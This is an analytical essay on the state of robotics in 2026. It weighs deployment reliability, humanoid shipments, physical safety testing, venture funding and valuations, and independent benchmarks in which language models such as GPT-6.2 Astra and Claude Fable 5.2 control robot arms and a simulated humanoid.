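The last column is a theoretical maximum because it assumes that the person never rests or walks anywhere and two robots never fail at once. But it shows why a success rate that sounds excellent in a laboratory can be useless to a business. At 90%, a customer needs at least one person for every two robots. At the 98.9% that Skild reported for S1 in an NVIDIA factory, a robot working at this pace would fail about every nine minutes.

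It matters whether Sereact's figure of one in 53,000 picks counts all failures or only those in which a person stepped in. A robot that drops an item and picks it up again has failed once but needed no help. If the figure counts only interventions, the robot may fail far more often and recover by itself. A customer would be equally happy, since it is the person's time that costs money. But the figure would then measure the whole system, including its ability to retry, and readers could not compare it with success rates per attempt such as π0.7's.

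A rate this low is also hard to establish in a laboratory. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 53,000 picks, researchers would need about 159,000 picks in a row without a failure, which would take eleven days of continuous work at 600 picks an hour. Warehouses routinely produce this much data, so Sereact is in a position to know the answer and could settle the question by publishing its definition.

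xBerry attributes the reliability to a world model. Sereact's Cortex 2.0 combines a VLA with a model that predicts the result of several possible movements, and the robot carries out the one with the best score. According to xBerry, this lets it handle new products and packaging without retraining. That would be real generalisation within one job, since a large warehouse may hold thousands of different products. The robot still only picks.

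### Skild's factory robots and Agility's Digit

Skild's software runs on hundreds of robots in factories, data centres and logistics centres, according to The Next Web. Some work on assembly lines at NVIDIA's factory in Houston, where Skild and the manufacturer Foxconn help produce Blackwell chips. Skild also has a deployment at LaGuardia Airport in New York. ABB Robotics and Universal Robots, two large makers of robot arms, are building Skild's software into their machines. The Next Web reports that Skild's revenue was roughly $30 million over less than six months of 2025.

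Skild still fine-tunes its model for each of these jobs, so the deployments are evidence that a broadly trained model can be a good starting point for paid work, but not that robots can handle unfamiliar tasks unaided. Skild's count of robots also doesn't measure how often people have to step in.

Agility Robotics' Digit, a two-legged humanoid, moves totes, the plastic bins that warehouses use for goods. According to *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026), an essay for the venture firm Alumni Ventures, Digit has worked eight-hour shifts at a Schaeffler bearing plant in South Carolina since early 2025 and has moved more than 100,000 totes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. The essay also reports that Toyota's Canadian plant signed a third contract in February.

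Digit's 100,000 totes are a small total for a warehouse. A picking robot handling 600 items an hour would reach that number in a week. The two jobs are not equivalent, though, because a tote is bigger than an item such as a box of toothpaste, and Digit has to walk with it.

Customers rent Digit, and Agility assumes in its investor materials that they pay about $8,500 a month, against a labour cost of about $30 an hour. At those rates, the robot has to replace about 283 hours of human work a month for the customer to break even. One eight-hour shift on 22 working days is only 176 hours, so a single shift is not enough even at human speed. At half human speed, Digit would have to work almost 19 hours a day, every day of the month. Beer similarly argues that robots should be judged by the cost per completed unit of work. He also discounts Agility's numbers because the company is preparing to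 list its shares.

Beer finds more broadly that the robots earning money in 2026 each do one thing in one environment, which is awkward for Benaich. Digit's paid hours, he finds, come almost entirely from moving totes. Amazon has deployed more than a million warehouse robots, all of them specialized. Beer has an interest in this conclusion because he invests in companies that build robots for specific jobs, but the deployments of Sereact and Agility fit it well. A GPT-2 moment might not change the pattern soon, because GPT-2 earned almost nothing.

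### How many humanoids do paid work?

Humanoid shipments are growing much faster than the evidence that humanoids do useful work. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and that forecasters expect around 82,000 to ship in 2026. That would be a 33-fold increase in two years. By comparison, factories use about 5 million industrial robots, most of which repeat a single task such as spray-painting cars.

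The total counts humanoids sold, or sometimes only delivered, regardless of their use. One that a university buys for experiments, or a company hires to dance at a trade show, counts the same as one that works shifts in a factory. Deloitte, cited by xBerry, forecasts 15,000 industrial humanoids. If both forecasts were right, fewer than a fifth of the humanoids would be for industry. The two forecasters may define a humanoid differently, so that fraction could easily be far off.

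China's Unitree aims to deliver 10,000 to 20,000 robots in 2026. Its G1 humanoid costs $13,500, less than two months' rent for a Digit by Agility's figures. xBerry thinks this price brings humanoids within reach of medium-sized manufacturers and smaller warehouses. Laboratories, schools and event organisers can afford them too and, unlike manufacturers, can use a robot that walks and waves but doesn't yet have the software to do a job.

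Targets need even more caution. xBerry also repeats Tesla's goal of 50,000 Optimus humanoids by the end of 2026. Tesla's and Unitree's targets together would account for 60,000 to 70,000 robots, most of the projected total. A company that builds humanoids may also use them in its own factories, where no outside customer judges whether they are worth the cost.

Skild's Gupta, whose company would profit if humanoids were ready, told The Next Web that their hardware isn't ready. Rachman and colleagues describe humanoids and other versatile AI robots as still "glitchy", and single out mechanical hands as far less dexterous than human ones. The three sites that use Digit are therefore better evidence of paid humanoid work than any shipment figure, and together they use a small number of robots for one task.

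### Physical harm

Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day if it acts as intended 99% of the time. Most of these mistakes would cost money in a factory, but one could kill a patient in a hospital.

A robot can also cause harm by doing what someone asked. Rachman and colleagues open with an imaginary care-home resident who tells a humanoid to run a "nice and toasty" bath. A robot that takes this too literally could scald a frail person without dropping anything or missing a step, and a test that only checks whether the bath is full would count this as a success.

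Factories have traditionally protected people from robot arms by fencing the arms off and cutting the power if anyone enters. This works because an arm bolted to the floor is usually safe once it stops. But a humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect, and a driverless car that stops in a fast lane is a hazard to other traffic. Because switching off may be unsafe, developers of robots that work outside fences have to make sure the machine takes a safe action instead.

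Driverless-car companies have the most developed way of testing for this. Waymo begins with simulation and closed-course trials, then moves to public roads in phases (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In a new city, it first runs the cars with a specialist on board, then offers driverless rides to employees, and finally to the public. Another AI system, which Waymo calls the Critic, looks for bad driving in simulation and on the road so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases.

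Road testing alone would take too long for a new entrant. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have a serious crash about once every 4.8 million miles. A company would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars are at least as safe. If Wayve's London fleet had 20 cars and each drove 100 miles a day, covering that distance would take almost 20 years. London's crash rate differs from that of American cities, but not by enough to make road testing alone practical.

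Companies therefore depend on the quality of their simulations. Waymo argues that simulated traffic has to react to the AI driver, which the recorded traffic in Wayve's GAIA-4 does not do. But realistic traffic is not enough. Waymo tests its software over billions of simulated miles, yet its cars drove into construction zones and did so again after they were corrected. Waymo says there is no substitute for driving without a human in the car, because it exposes situations that simulations and supervised tests hide. If that is true, part of the testing happens on public roads, where other road users bear some of the risk.

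Robots that handle objects have an advantage here because a warehouse can keep people away from a picking arm while its software improves, and a dropped item rarely hurts anyone. Sereact's system also checks movements in a simulation before carrying them out, much as Waymo's separate safety system checks each path. Neither safeguard works in a home, where people and pets can't be kept at a distance and the robot will meet objects no engineer thought to simulate. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind quoted by Rachman and colleagues, thinks robots are 5 to 10 years away from being part of daily life.

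## What does the money going into robotics show?

Investors are putting money into robotics much faster than customers are putting robots to work. The amount is harder to determine, and Benaich's report is little help. The launch essay puts the 2026 capital spending of four American technology giants at about $733 billion and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion, but it gives no total for robotics. PyTorchKR shows that the headline robotics number on the Explore page is a count of Waymo's miles.

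The closest figure from Benaich's State of AI Report covers only humanoids. *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* reports that investors put roughly $3 billion into them in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024.

### How much have investors put in?

*Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports the largest count, from the venture firm F-Prime Capital. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* covers 2025. Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* uses data from Crunchbase, a company that tracks start-ups. ION Analytics uses data from Mergermarket, whose North American figure includes acquisitions, and The Robot Report (2026) cites a count by The Wall Street Journal.

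| Counted by | Period | Total | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Prime | 2025 | $22.1 billion | Probably included |
| F-Prime | January to September 2026 | $50.7 billion | Probably included |
| PitchBook | 2025 | $27.6 billion | Not among its categories |
| Crunchbase | July to September 2026 | $9.9 billion | Unclear |
| Mergermarket | January to March 2026 | $24.2 billion | Included |
| The Wall Street Journal | January to July 2026 | Over $23 billion | Included |

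F-Prime expects $60.7 billion for the whole of 2026, almost as much as in the previous four years combined. But these totals depend heavily on what each firm counts as robotics. F-Prime uses PitchBook's data, yet its total for 2025 is $5.5 billion below PitchBook's own. PitchBook's eight categories include medical, farm and defence robots, as well as components.

Driverless cars make the biggest difference to the totals. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, about two-thirds of Mergermarket's total for the quarter. F-Prime's count is so far above the others that it almost certainly includes that round too. Without it, F-Prime's 2026 projection would be $44.7 billion, double the 2025 total instead of nearly triple.

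Doubling is still fast growth, and Waymo doesn't account for all of it. Crunchbase's funding total for the third quarter of 2026, months after Waymo's round, was more than twice the $4.3 billion raised a year earlier. Institutional Investor also reports that about 75 robotics companies worth at least $1 billion have raised money in the past three years, and that 45 of them first reached that value in 2026.

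Investors were spending more on almost everything, though. SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026) gives Crunchbase's totals for all start-ups, which were $510 billion in the first half of 2026 and $440 billion in all of 2025. At that pace, venture funding in 2026 would be 2.3 times the 2025 figure. F-Prime projects 2.7 times for robotics. Much of the boom in robotics may therefore just be the boom in AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic raised 43% of the first-half total, so robotics could still have grown much faster than the rest of the market.

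Much of the money also has little to do with Benaich's claim. PitchBook's total includes companies that build milking robots for one kind of farm as well as developers of general-purpose robot models. CB Insights' *The State of AI Report*, which is unrelated to Benaich's, found that robotics had the largest share of AI deals in 2025, at 11.4%. That measures how many companies found backers, and many of those companies may be building specialised machines.

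### How do valuations compare with revenue?

Figure, which makes humanoids for homes and factories, closed a round of more than $1 billion in September 2025 that valued the company at $39 billion, up from $2.6 billion nineteen months earlier. Newcomer's *The Humanoid Robot Delusion* points out that Figure had not deployed its robots at scale, and that former employees had complained to The Wall Street Journal about deceptive marketing.

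Skild raised a $1.4 billion round in the first seven months of 2026. Its reported revenue was roughly $30 million over less than six months of 2025. Even at that pace for a full year, the round would equal about 23 years of revenue, and the company's valuation is higher than the amount it raised.

Physical Intelligence has similar backing. *Waymo hits record $110B valuation* (Mossalgue, 2026) described it in February as having $1 billion "to teach robots everything", eight months before the company opened its latest models to outside developers.

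Waymo has far more customers. Its February funding round valued it at $126 billion, and it now provides an estimated 550,000 to 700,000 rides a week. Assuming an average fare of $20, those rides would bring in about $570 million to $730 million a year, which would make Waymo's valuation roughly 200 times its fare revenue.

Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is the easiest to check because it is now publicly traded. It merged with a SPAC, a shell company that raises cash on the stock exchange and then looks for a business to buy. Beer puts the deal at roughly $2.5 billion, and AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Robotics & physical AI* reports that Agility has begun trading on Nasdaq.

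Agility assumes customers pay $8,500 a month to rent each Digit, or $102,000 a year. The company would need to rent out about 2,450 of them to earn a tenth of its valuation in annual revenue. That is almost as many humanoids as all manufacturers shipped in 2024.

Agility could make a good profit on each robot. It says that running a Digit costs it $10 to $12 an hour, and it expects this to fall to $2 or $3 once it produces more of them. A customer breaks even at about 283 hours a month, and at that level of use Agility would keep more than $5,000 of the monthly rent. These are Agility's own figures, but a listed company has to publish accounts, so outsiders will soon be able to compare them with what it earns. Those accounts will be better evidence of whether humanoids are profitable than any private valuation.

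### Why would anyone pay so much so early?

Investors can value a company highly even if they think it will probably fail. Suppose Figure would be worth $500 billion if general-purpose humanoids work and nothing if they don't. Ignoring the years of waiting for a return, an investor who put the chance of success at 8% could justify paying $39 billion for the company.

Some backers also have reasons to invest besides the return on their shares. NVIDIA invests in Figure and sells chips to robot developers. If the field grows, NVIDIA can profit from those sales even if its Figure shares lose value. It also supplies Skild and is one of its customers.

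Rivalry is another motive for investing in humanoids. Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* cites UBTech, a Chinese company that reported its humanoids to be 30% to 50% less efficient than human workers. It argues that UBTech persists largely because Tesla is building humanoids, which threatens the carmaker BYD, one of UBTech's closest partners. If that is right, part of the spending on humanoids is meant to protect companies in case a competitor succeeds with them.

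### The humanoid forecast that failed

A wrong prediction in Benaich's own series shows how poorly funding tracks usefulness. The 2024 edition predicted that investment in humanoids would "trail off" within a year as their makers struggled to achieve product-market fit, meaning a product that enough customers want and keep paying for.

The forecast had sensible reasons behind it. Air Street Press asked in its *State of AI outtakes* what humanoids would add when cheaper machines with ordinary parts and AI software could already do most warehouse jobs. It also compared humanoids with driverless cars, whose developers had made extravagant promises and fallen short.

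Investment in humanoids more than doubled in 2025. Figure's funding round accounted for over a third of the total, but other companies raised nearly $2 billion, more than the whole field had raised the year before.

In the post-mortem, State of AI Report calls the question about the product "reasonable" but the prediction about investment wrong. It argues that advances in foundation models made general-purpose robots seem newly plausible, and that investors then put in money without waiting for sales, on the chance that robots would become a platform on which other companies build products. The report calls the pull of such a story "narrative gravity".

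The lesson it draws is that "will humanoids work commercially" and "will capital keep funding the attempt" are separate questions, and the answers can differ for years. A useful forecast about robots therefore has to specify which of four things it is about:

- technical capability, or what the robot can do
- repeat deployment, or whether customers order more after a pilot
- unit economics, or whether each robot earns more than it costs
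- financing appetite, or whether investors will keep paying

Figure's $39 billion valuation shows only that investors are willing to fund the company. It can't support Benaich's claim of a "GPT-2 moment", which is about technical capability. And if investors are paying because they, like Benaich, believe that foundation models will make robots general-purpose, treating their money as evidence for that belief would count it twice.

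To his credit, Benaich doesn't use funding totals to support his claim in the launch essay.

The post-mortem also lists the evidence that would settle the commercial question: whether customers renew, how many hours the robots work, how often people intervene, and what maintenance, safety and integration cost. Hardly any of this is public for humanoids. Air Street thinks its scepticism about deployment "may still prove directionally right".

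### How good are the report's forecasts about money?

Of the 69 State of AI Report forecasts graded so far, 48% were full hits, and the score rises to 57% if a partial hit counts as half. That record is respectable because many of the forecasts named a specific and unlikely event. Benaich's team grades its own forecasts, and it advises readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion.

Investment is one of the subjects the State of AI Report has forecast least accurately. A July 2026 analysis scored its investment forecasts at 38%, with half credit for partial hits, but there were only four: one hit, one partial hit and two misses. Changing one miss to a hit would have raised the score by 25 points.

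The humanoid miss isn't among the four because State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists it under "Industry", a category that scored 75%. Moving it to investment, where it seems to belong, would lower the investment score to 30%. With so few cases, neither number is strong evidence of Benaich's skill, but nobody should rely on the series to predict where money will go next.

A much older forecast about physical AI did better. The 2019 edition predicted that no company's self-driving cars would cover more than 15 million miles that year, and the leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million. This forecast was as sceptical as the one about humanoids, but it predicted how far the cars would drive rather than what investors would do. Waymo's recent pace is about 6 million miles a week, enough to cover 15 million in two and a half weeks, so the same scepticism would have been a poor guide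 to the next seven years.

None of the nine forecasts for 2027 is about robots, driverless cars or investment in either. The closest is that an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to its model. A robot could conceivably do this. Benaich could have turned any item on the post-mortem's list into a forecast, for example that a humanoid maker will publish its intervention rate or that a customer will renew a contract for 100 robots.

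### Chinese AI labs enter the field

Companies best known for chatbots are also moving into robotics. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot were hiring researchers for physical AI. According to InternetUA's summary of the story, *Китайські компанії DeepSeek і Moonshot розробляють фізичний ШІ для роботів* (2026), DeepSeek wants to give its models "eyes and a body". Moonshot and another lab, Z.ai, already have small teams, and a fourth, MiniMax, has advertised similar jobs.

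DeepSeek has bought shares in robot makers as well. In August, Dina (2026) reported in *DeepSeek raises $8bn and buys into a robot maker* that DeepSeek was raising $8 billion at a $74 billion valuation and had taken a stake in Unitree. The stake was worth about $21 million, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, and came with an agreement to work together on AI models for humanoids. In October, DeepSeek joined Grid Robotics' first funding round.

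The Unitree stake is about 0.25% of the $8 billion, so robotics remains a small investment for DeepSeek. Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026) describes a DeepSeek job advertisement for a researcher to work on data, algorithms and robot control together, which suggests a team at an early stage.

These labs have a technical reason to think their experience will carry over. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in October that OpenAI's GPT-6 had helped robots make breakthroughs in task planning and navigation. π0.7 could not plan the air fryer task until a person coached it. Wang did not claim that GPT-6 had solved precise hand control, which is a different problem.

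Stock-market investors were less careful to distinguish modelling objects from controlling robots. MiniMax's shares rose by almost 30% at one point on 4 December, after its new M4 model won praise for modelling objects in three dimensions. ifeng notes that a model that is good at this cannot necessarily direct a robot through a complicated task.

China already has plenty of robots for such models to control. Its factories made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to official figures, and may make more than 100,000 over the full year, while forecasters expected only 82,000 to ship worldwide. The government treats humanoids as a national priority, so production can grow ahead of demand. Prof G Media reports that fewer than 10% of the humanoids made in the previous year went into real-world use, and that most buyers were universities.

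Robots still lack software that makes them useful in more than one job. The Business Times' *China’s robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026) attributes the investment boom to the search for that software.

### What can the money buy?

Funding affects whether Benaich turns out to be right, because it can pay for the data that robots lack. If an hour of teleoperation costs $100 for the operator, the robot and checking the recordings, a tenth of Skild's $1.4 billion would buy 1.4 million hours. That is 14 times the largest amount of data in the S1 experiment and more than four times Bessemer's estimate of all robot manipulation ever recorded.

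If performance keeps improving with data as it did in that experiment, this spending should produce better robots. The money would be poorly spent if the improvement levelled off or if the recordings kept covering the same few tasks. Even 1.4 million hours is only about 0.14% of the video on the internet, so the spending reduces the data gap with language models but doesn't close it.

Some companies can collect training data while earning revenue. TerraFirma fits existing construction machines with robotic controls and hires champion video-game players to operate them. The operators' digging could supply training data, although the company still has to pay them. TerraFirma raised $290 million at a valuation of $2.9 billion, AIAIAI.FYI reports.

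Smaller companies also have less time before their money runs out. Enchanted Tools, a French maker of service robots, went into liquidation less than six months after presenting a new generation of its robot, and is looking for a buyer by 11 December.

Driverless cars show how much time a company may need. According to Air Street Press, Waymo needed fifteen years, more than $10 billion and some luck before its service began to grow quickly. Few investors would have waited that long for a company without the backing of Alphabet, Google's parent. Apple gave up on its car despite having even more money.

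## What do independent tests of robots show?

Most of the evidence for the new robot models comes from the companies that built them. Newman notes that even most people in AI cannot try one, because robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT. In the autumn of 2026, several outside groups published tests. Their results do not fit well with Benaich's account, because general language models received the highest ratings, ahead of models built for robots.

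### The position in 2025

In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI, the best method on the RLBench robot benchmark had a success rate of 89.4%, while the best team on another benchmark, BEHAVIOR-1K, reached 12.4%. The chapter's summary presents the second figure as the success rate on "real household tasks" and attributes the gap to the difference between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes.

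That is misleading because both benchmarks are simulations, as the chapter later makes clear. They differ in what the robot has to do. RLBench, in the version used here, has 18 short tasks, such as stacking objects, and developers get 100 demonstrations of each. BEHAVIOR-1K has 1,000 activities, which its designers drew from surveys of what people want robots to help with. The robot has to move around a simulated home and finish a long series of steps.

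Task length alone could explain a gap this large. If a robot succeeds at 89.4% of short steps and must complete 19 in a row, it finishes about 12% of the time (0.894 to the 19th power). This calculation is only an illustration, since the two tests used different policies, but it shows that robots with similar skill can score 89% on short tasks and 12% on long ones.

With partial credit, the winning team scored about 26% on BEHAVIOR-1K, twice the share of tasks it finished. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* also shows how much a result can depend on whether developers have seen the test, because it lists success rates on both a public set and a set that the organisers held back.

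| Team | Public set | Held-back set |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 11.2% | 12.4% |
| Comet (NVIDIA) | 14.4% | 11.4% |
| SimpleAI Robot | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| The North Star (Huawei) | 12.8% | 7.6% |

The winner would have come last among these four teams on the public set. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, but three of the four did worse on the tasks they couldn't practise on.

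### Why robots are hard to rank

It is harder to give every robot the same test than to ask every chatbot the same questions. *RoboArena* (2025), which proposes testing robots across many sites, points out that testers would have to reproduce the layout and lighting of each scene, and that even robots of the same make differ slightly. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* adds that physical tests are slow and expensive. NVIDIA, which sells simulation software, proposes testing robots in simulation.

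Some simulators' scores correlate well with real performance, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* gives PolaRiS as an example. But PolaRiS's developers chose which policies to test when they wrote their paper and haven't added newer ones, so it can't show which policies are ahead now.

RoboArena avoids the need to match scenes by comparing policies in pairs. Two policies attempt the same task in the same place, and testers record which did better. They can test the next pair in a different laboratory. After enough comparisons, a formula turns the wins and losses into ratings, as in chess. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* favours such tournaments because they need fewer expensive trials, and because outsiders keep adding new tasks, which makes it harder to tune a policy to the test. But the ratings only rank the policies against each other,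 so even the best one may be useless for a job.

### The Robot Intelligence Index

Playground, a company that tracks robot benchmarks, publishes ratings on the same kind of scale. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from 23 November, explains how to read its Robot Intelligence Index. The difference between two policies' ratings gives the odds that one will outscore the other on the same benchmark:

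odds that A outscores B = 10^((R_A − R_B) / 400)

R_A and R_B are the two ratings.

| Lead in points | Odds | Chance of the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Playground measures progress against π0, which was the best policy in the index in October 2024 and has a rating of about 1,250. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, has a rating of 2,051. With a lead of about 800 points, the odds that it outscores π0 are about 100 to 1.

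The odds measure how consistently one policy beats another across benchmarks, so they don't mean that Astra completes 100 times as many tasks. A policy that succeeds in 10 trials out of 100 loses both to one that succeeds in 12 and to one that succeeds in 95, so the odds can keep rising even if the margins are modest.

With that caveat, the leading policy's odds against π0 grew 2.4-fold between August 2025 and August 2026, then more than ninefold in the next three months. Nine of the ten highest-ranked policies came out in those three months, and the top two, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are both general language models.

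Since January 2025, Playground has also tracked the share of tasks across five benchmarks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in three months. I find this more persuasive than counting wins over the two-year-old π0, because it measures whether robots finish their tasks. But most of the tasks still miss the 80% threshold, which is far below the 99.9% that Bessemer's partners want for production work.

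Results changed the most on precision tasks. Playground found no measurable progress on them in the year to August 2026, but the leader's odds then rose 21-fold.

### How a language model moves an arm

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 produce text, so they need some way to turn it into movement. Playground says coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, do this by writing code. Suppose someone asks for the red block to go into the bowl:

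1. The model receives a camera image and works out where the block and the bowl are.
2. It writes a short program that moves the gripper above the block, lowers it, closes it, lifts it, moves it over the bowl and opens it.
3. Ordinary software converts each gripper position into joint angles, a calculation called inverse kinematics, and the motors follow them.
4. The model looks at a new image. If the block is still on the table, it changes the program, perhaps by lowering the gripper another centimetre, and tries again.
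5. It can save the working program, along with notes on what went wrong, for the next attempt.

Nobody has to record demonstrations, and the model's weights do not change. The model can also skip the program and choose each gripper position directly from the images, which is closer to what a VLA does.

How well language models control robots depends heavily on the setup. In tests Anthropic ran in July 2026, the models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly. They could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller or had simple tools for orientation. Anthropic sells this kind of model and so had an interest in the outcome, but the result was not very favorable.

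*CaP-X*, by Fu, Yu and colleagues, introduces a benchmark for programs that combine ready-made functions for perception and control. Language models did badly without human-designed functions, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*. The researchers recovered much of the lost performance with a system that generates several candidate programs and has a supervising agent merge them. Using only low-level functions, the system matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks.

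More help from people does not always improve results, though. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests on a two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells data to AI developers. When GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, controlled the robot from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder object-selection test, compared with 30% for a conventional control system. But when Astra had to choose from a list of predefined movements by reading their descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at a simpler test. A likely reason is that a fixed list leaves no room for small corrections.

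GPT-6 Astra was much less reliable at fitting an object into a slot than at putting one into a bowl. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that it put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The puzzle requires fine control of contact and force. With so few attempts, the true success rate for the puzzle could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, but it is clearly far below the rate for the bowl.

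RoboColiseum, a platform for simulated tests, compared four language models with policies built for robots in October 2026. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% overall, effectively tied with GPT-6 Astra at 75.99%. The language models did far better than the robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four scored lower than a dedicated policy called Paimon on general manipulation, such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

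In one RoboColiseum task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When told to hold the pot by the handles, the model lifted it with both hands. In another task, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts when its prompt included a record of earlier actions, but in only two when the testers removed that record. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it.

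### A language model in a humanoid body

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, previewed its first robotics test, AA-Robotics v0.1, in October 2026. In that test, language models controlled physical robot arms in the company's laboratory. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces the next test, AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, in which the models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

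The test has ten tasks. For each, a model gets five practice episodes in different scenes and may write notes and code as it goes. Artificial Analysis then deletes everything except those files. Next, the model attempts ten new scored scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout. It starts each one from a fresh copy of the files, so it can use what it learned in practice but not what it learned in earlier scored scenes.

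A full success earns 100 points and partial progress earns some of them.

| Model | Average score | Full successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Astra's lead is probably real. The difference between Fable and Sol is two episodes, too few to rank them.

The models' averages combine very uneven results across tasks. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. Astra also succeeded in every episode of playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives by conveyor. Those three tasks and navigation account for 40 of its 61 successes. It never succeeded at laundry, and it succeeded in 21 of 50 episodes across the other five tasks: making a chess move, putting a box on a shelf, loading a dishwasher,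 pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants.

In 90 attempts, the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack and no laundry into the washing machine.

Households would probably value those two tasks most, and they are also the kind of work dedicated robot models do best, as π0.7's T-shirt folding showed. The comparison is loose because π0.7 used a physical arm with a simple gripper, and a simulator's crude model of cloth may make laundry harder than it really is. Still, it suggests that language models can work out how to do a household task long before they can handle the objects involved.

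### Time and money

Language models are slow even when they succeed. In the RoboColiseum tests of instruction following, GPT-6 Astra's control system took 32.5 minutes on average. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the average rose to 58 minutes, and the model made more than twice as many decisions. 机器之心 reports that when someone connected Astra directly to a four-legged robot that needs 50 commands a second, the robot ran for five seconds.

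The costs are also high. Toropov's episodes cost about $5 each. Playground looked at harder tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with real robots. The top language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens.

Those totals include failed attempts. If a robot succeeds once in ten attempts, each attempt takes about three minutes and costs $11.50. Playground bases its projection for late 2027 on these per-attempt figures. If the pace of improvement since September continues for another year, the top system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks, at about three minutes and $12 each, "purely by failing less". If progress returns to the average of the past two years, the system would finish about a quarter of them.

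Even in the optimistic case, work at $12 for three minutes costs $240 an hour, eight times the $30 that Agility assumes for human labour. To compete on price, language models would also need cheaper tokens or fewer of them. Saved programs could help, because a model that has written a reliable program for one machine could run it thousands of times without generating new code, as long as the scene doesn't change much. A factory could meet that condition, unlike a home.

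### Can three months support a forecast?

Playground calculates that the leader's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years and have doubled about every five weeks since September. At the faster rate, the odds would grow more than 1,000-fold in the next year.

Two releases added 281 points in eight days, about three-quarters of the three-month gain. The lead stayed near 20 to 1 until Fable 5.2 raised it to 50 to 1 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised it to 104 to 1. Playground's fast trend starts on 1 September, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ends six days after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Including a jump at each end makes the trend too steep. If no better model appeared until mid-February, the same rise would mean a doubling about every ten weeks.

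Ten weeks would still be twice as fast as before, so I believe the acceleration but not the precise rate. Playground has some stake in the more exciting interpretation, because it invites developers to apply to have their models evaluated. However, it doesn't build the models it ranks, and it is open about how slow and costly they are.

The content of the benchmarks is a bigger problem for the forecast. Developers can study public tasks, and the BEHAVIOR results show how scores can drop on tasks they haven't seen. A new test, Robots' Last Exam, opened to the public on 28 November with ten scenes from real workplaces, including making milk tea, making coffee and working as a cashier. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation, according to Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). Ten scenes are too few to support a general conclusion, and a zero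 can hide partial progress. But these are the two highest-rated systems in Playground's index, and the result came five days after Playground published its forecast.

Hardly any of these scores measure safety. Stanford HAI describes one benchmark that does, ResponsibleRobotBench, which has 23 tasks involving electrical, fire, chemical and human-related hazards. A robot passes only if it finishes the job and avoids the hazard. GPT-4o scored highest, at 64%, but it is a 2024 model, so its score is weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

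### Which training deserves the credit?

Benaich's explanation was broader pre-training together with new robot hardware and data. He gave it in early October, before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead. Their success supports the part about pre-training, since language models have the broadest pre-training of any system in these tests. VLAs already build on that pre-training.

This result weakens the other half of the explanation, which is about changes in robotics. New robot hardware and better ways of recording demonstrations don't explain why a language model suddenly controls an arm well. Playground finds that dedicated robot models are still improving at the older, slower pace. If general models stay ahead, the shortage of robot data, which has shaped most of the field's strategy, would matter less than Skild and Physical Intelligence have assumed.

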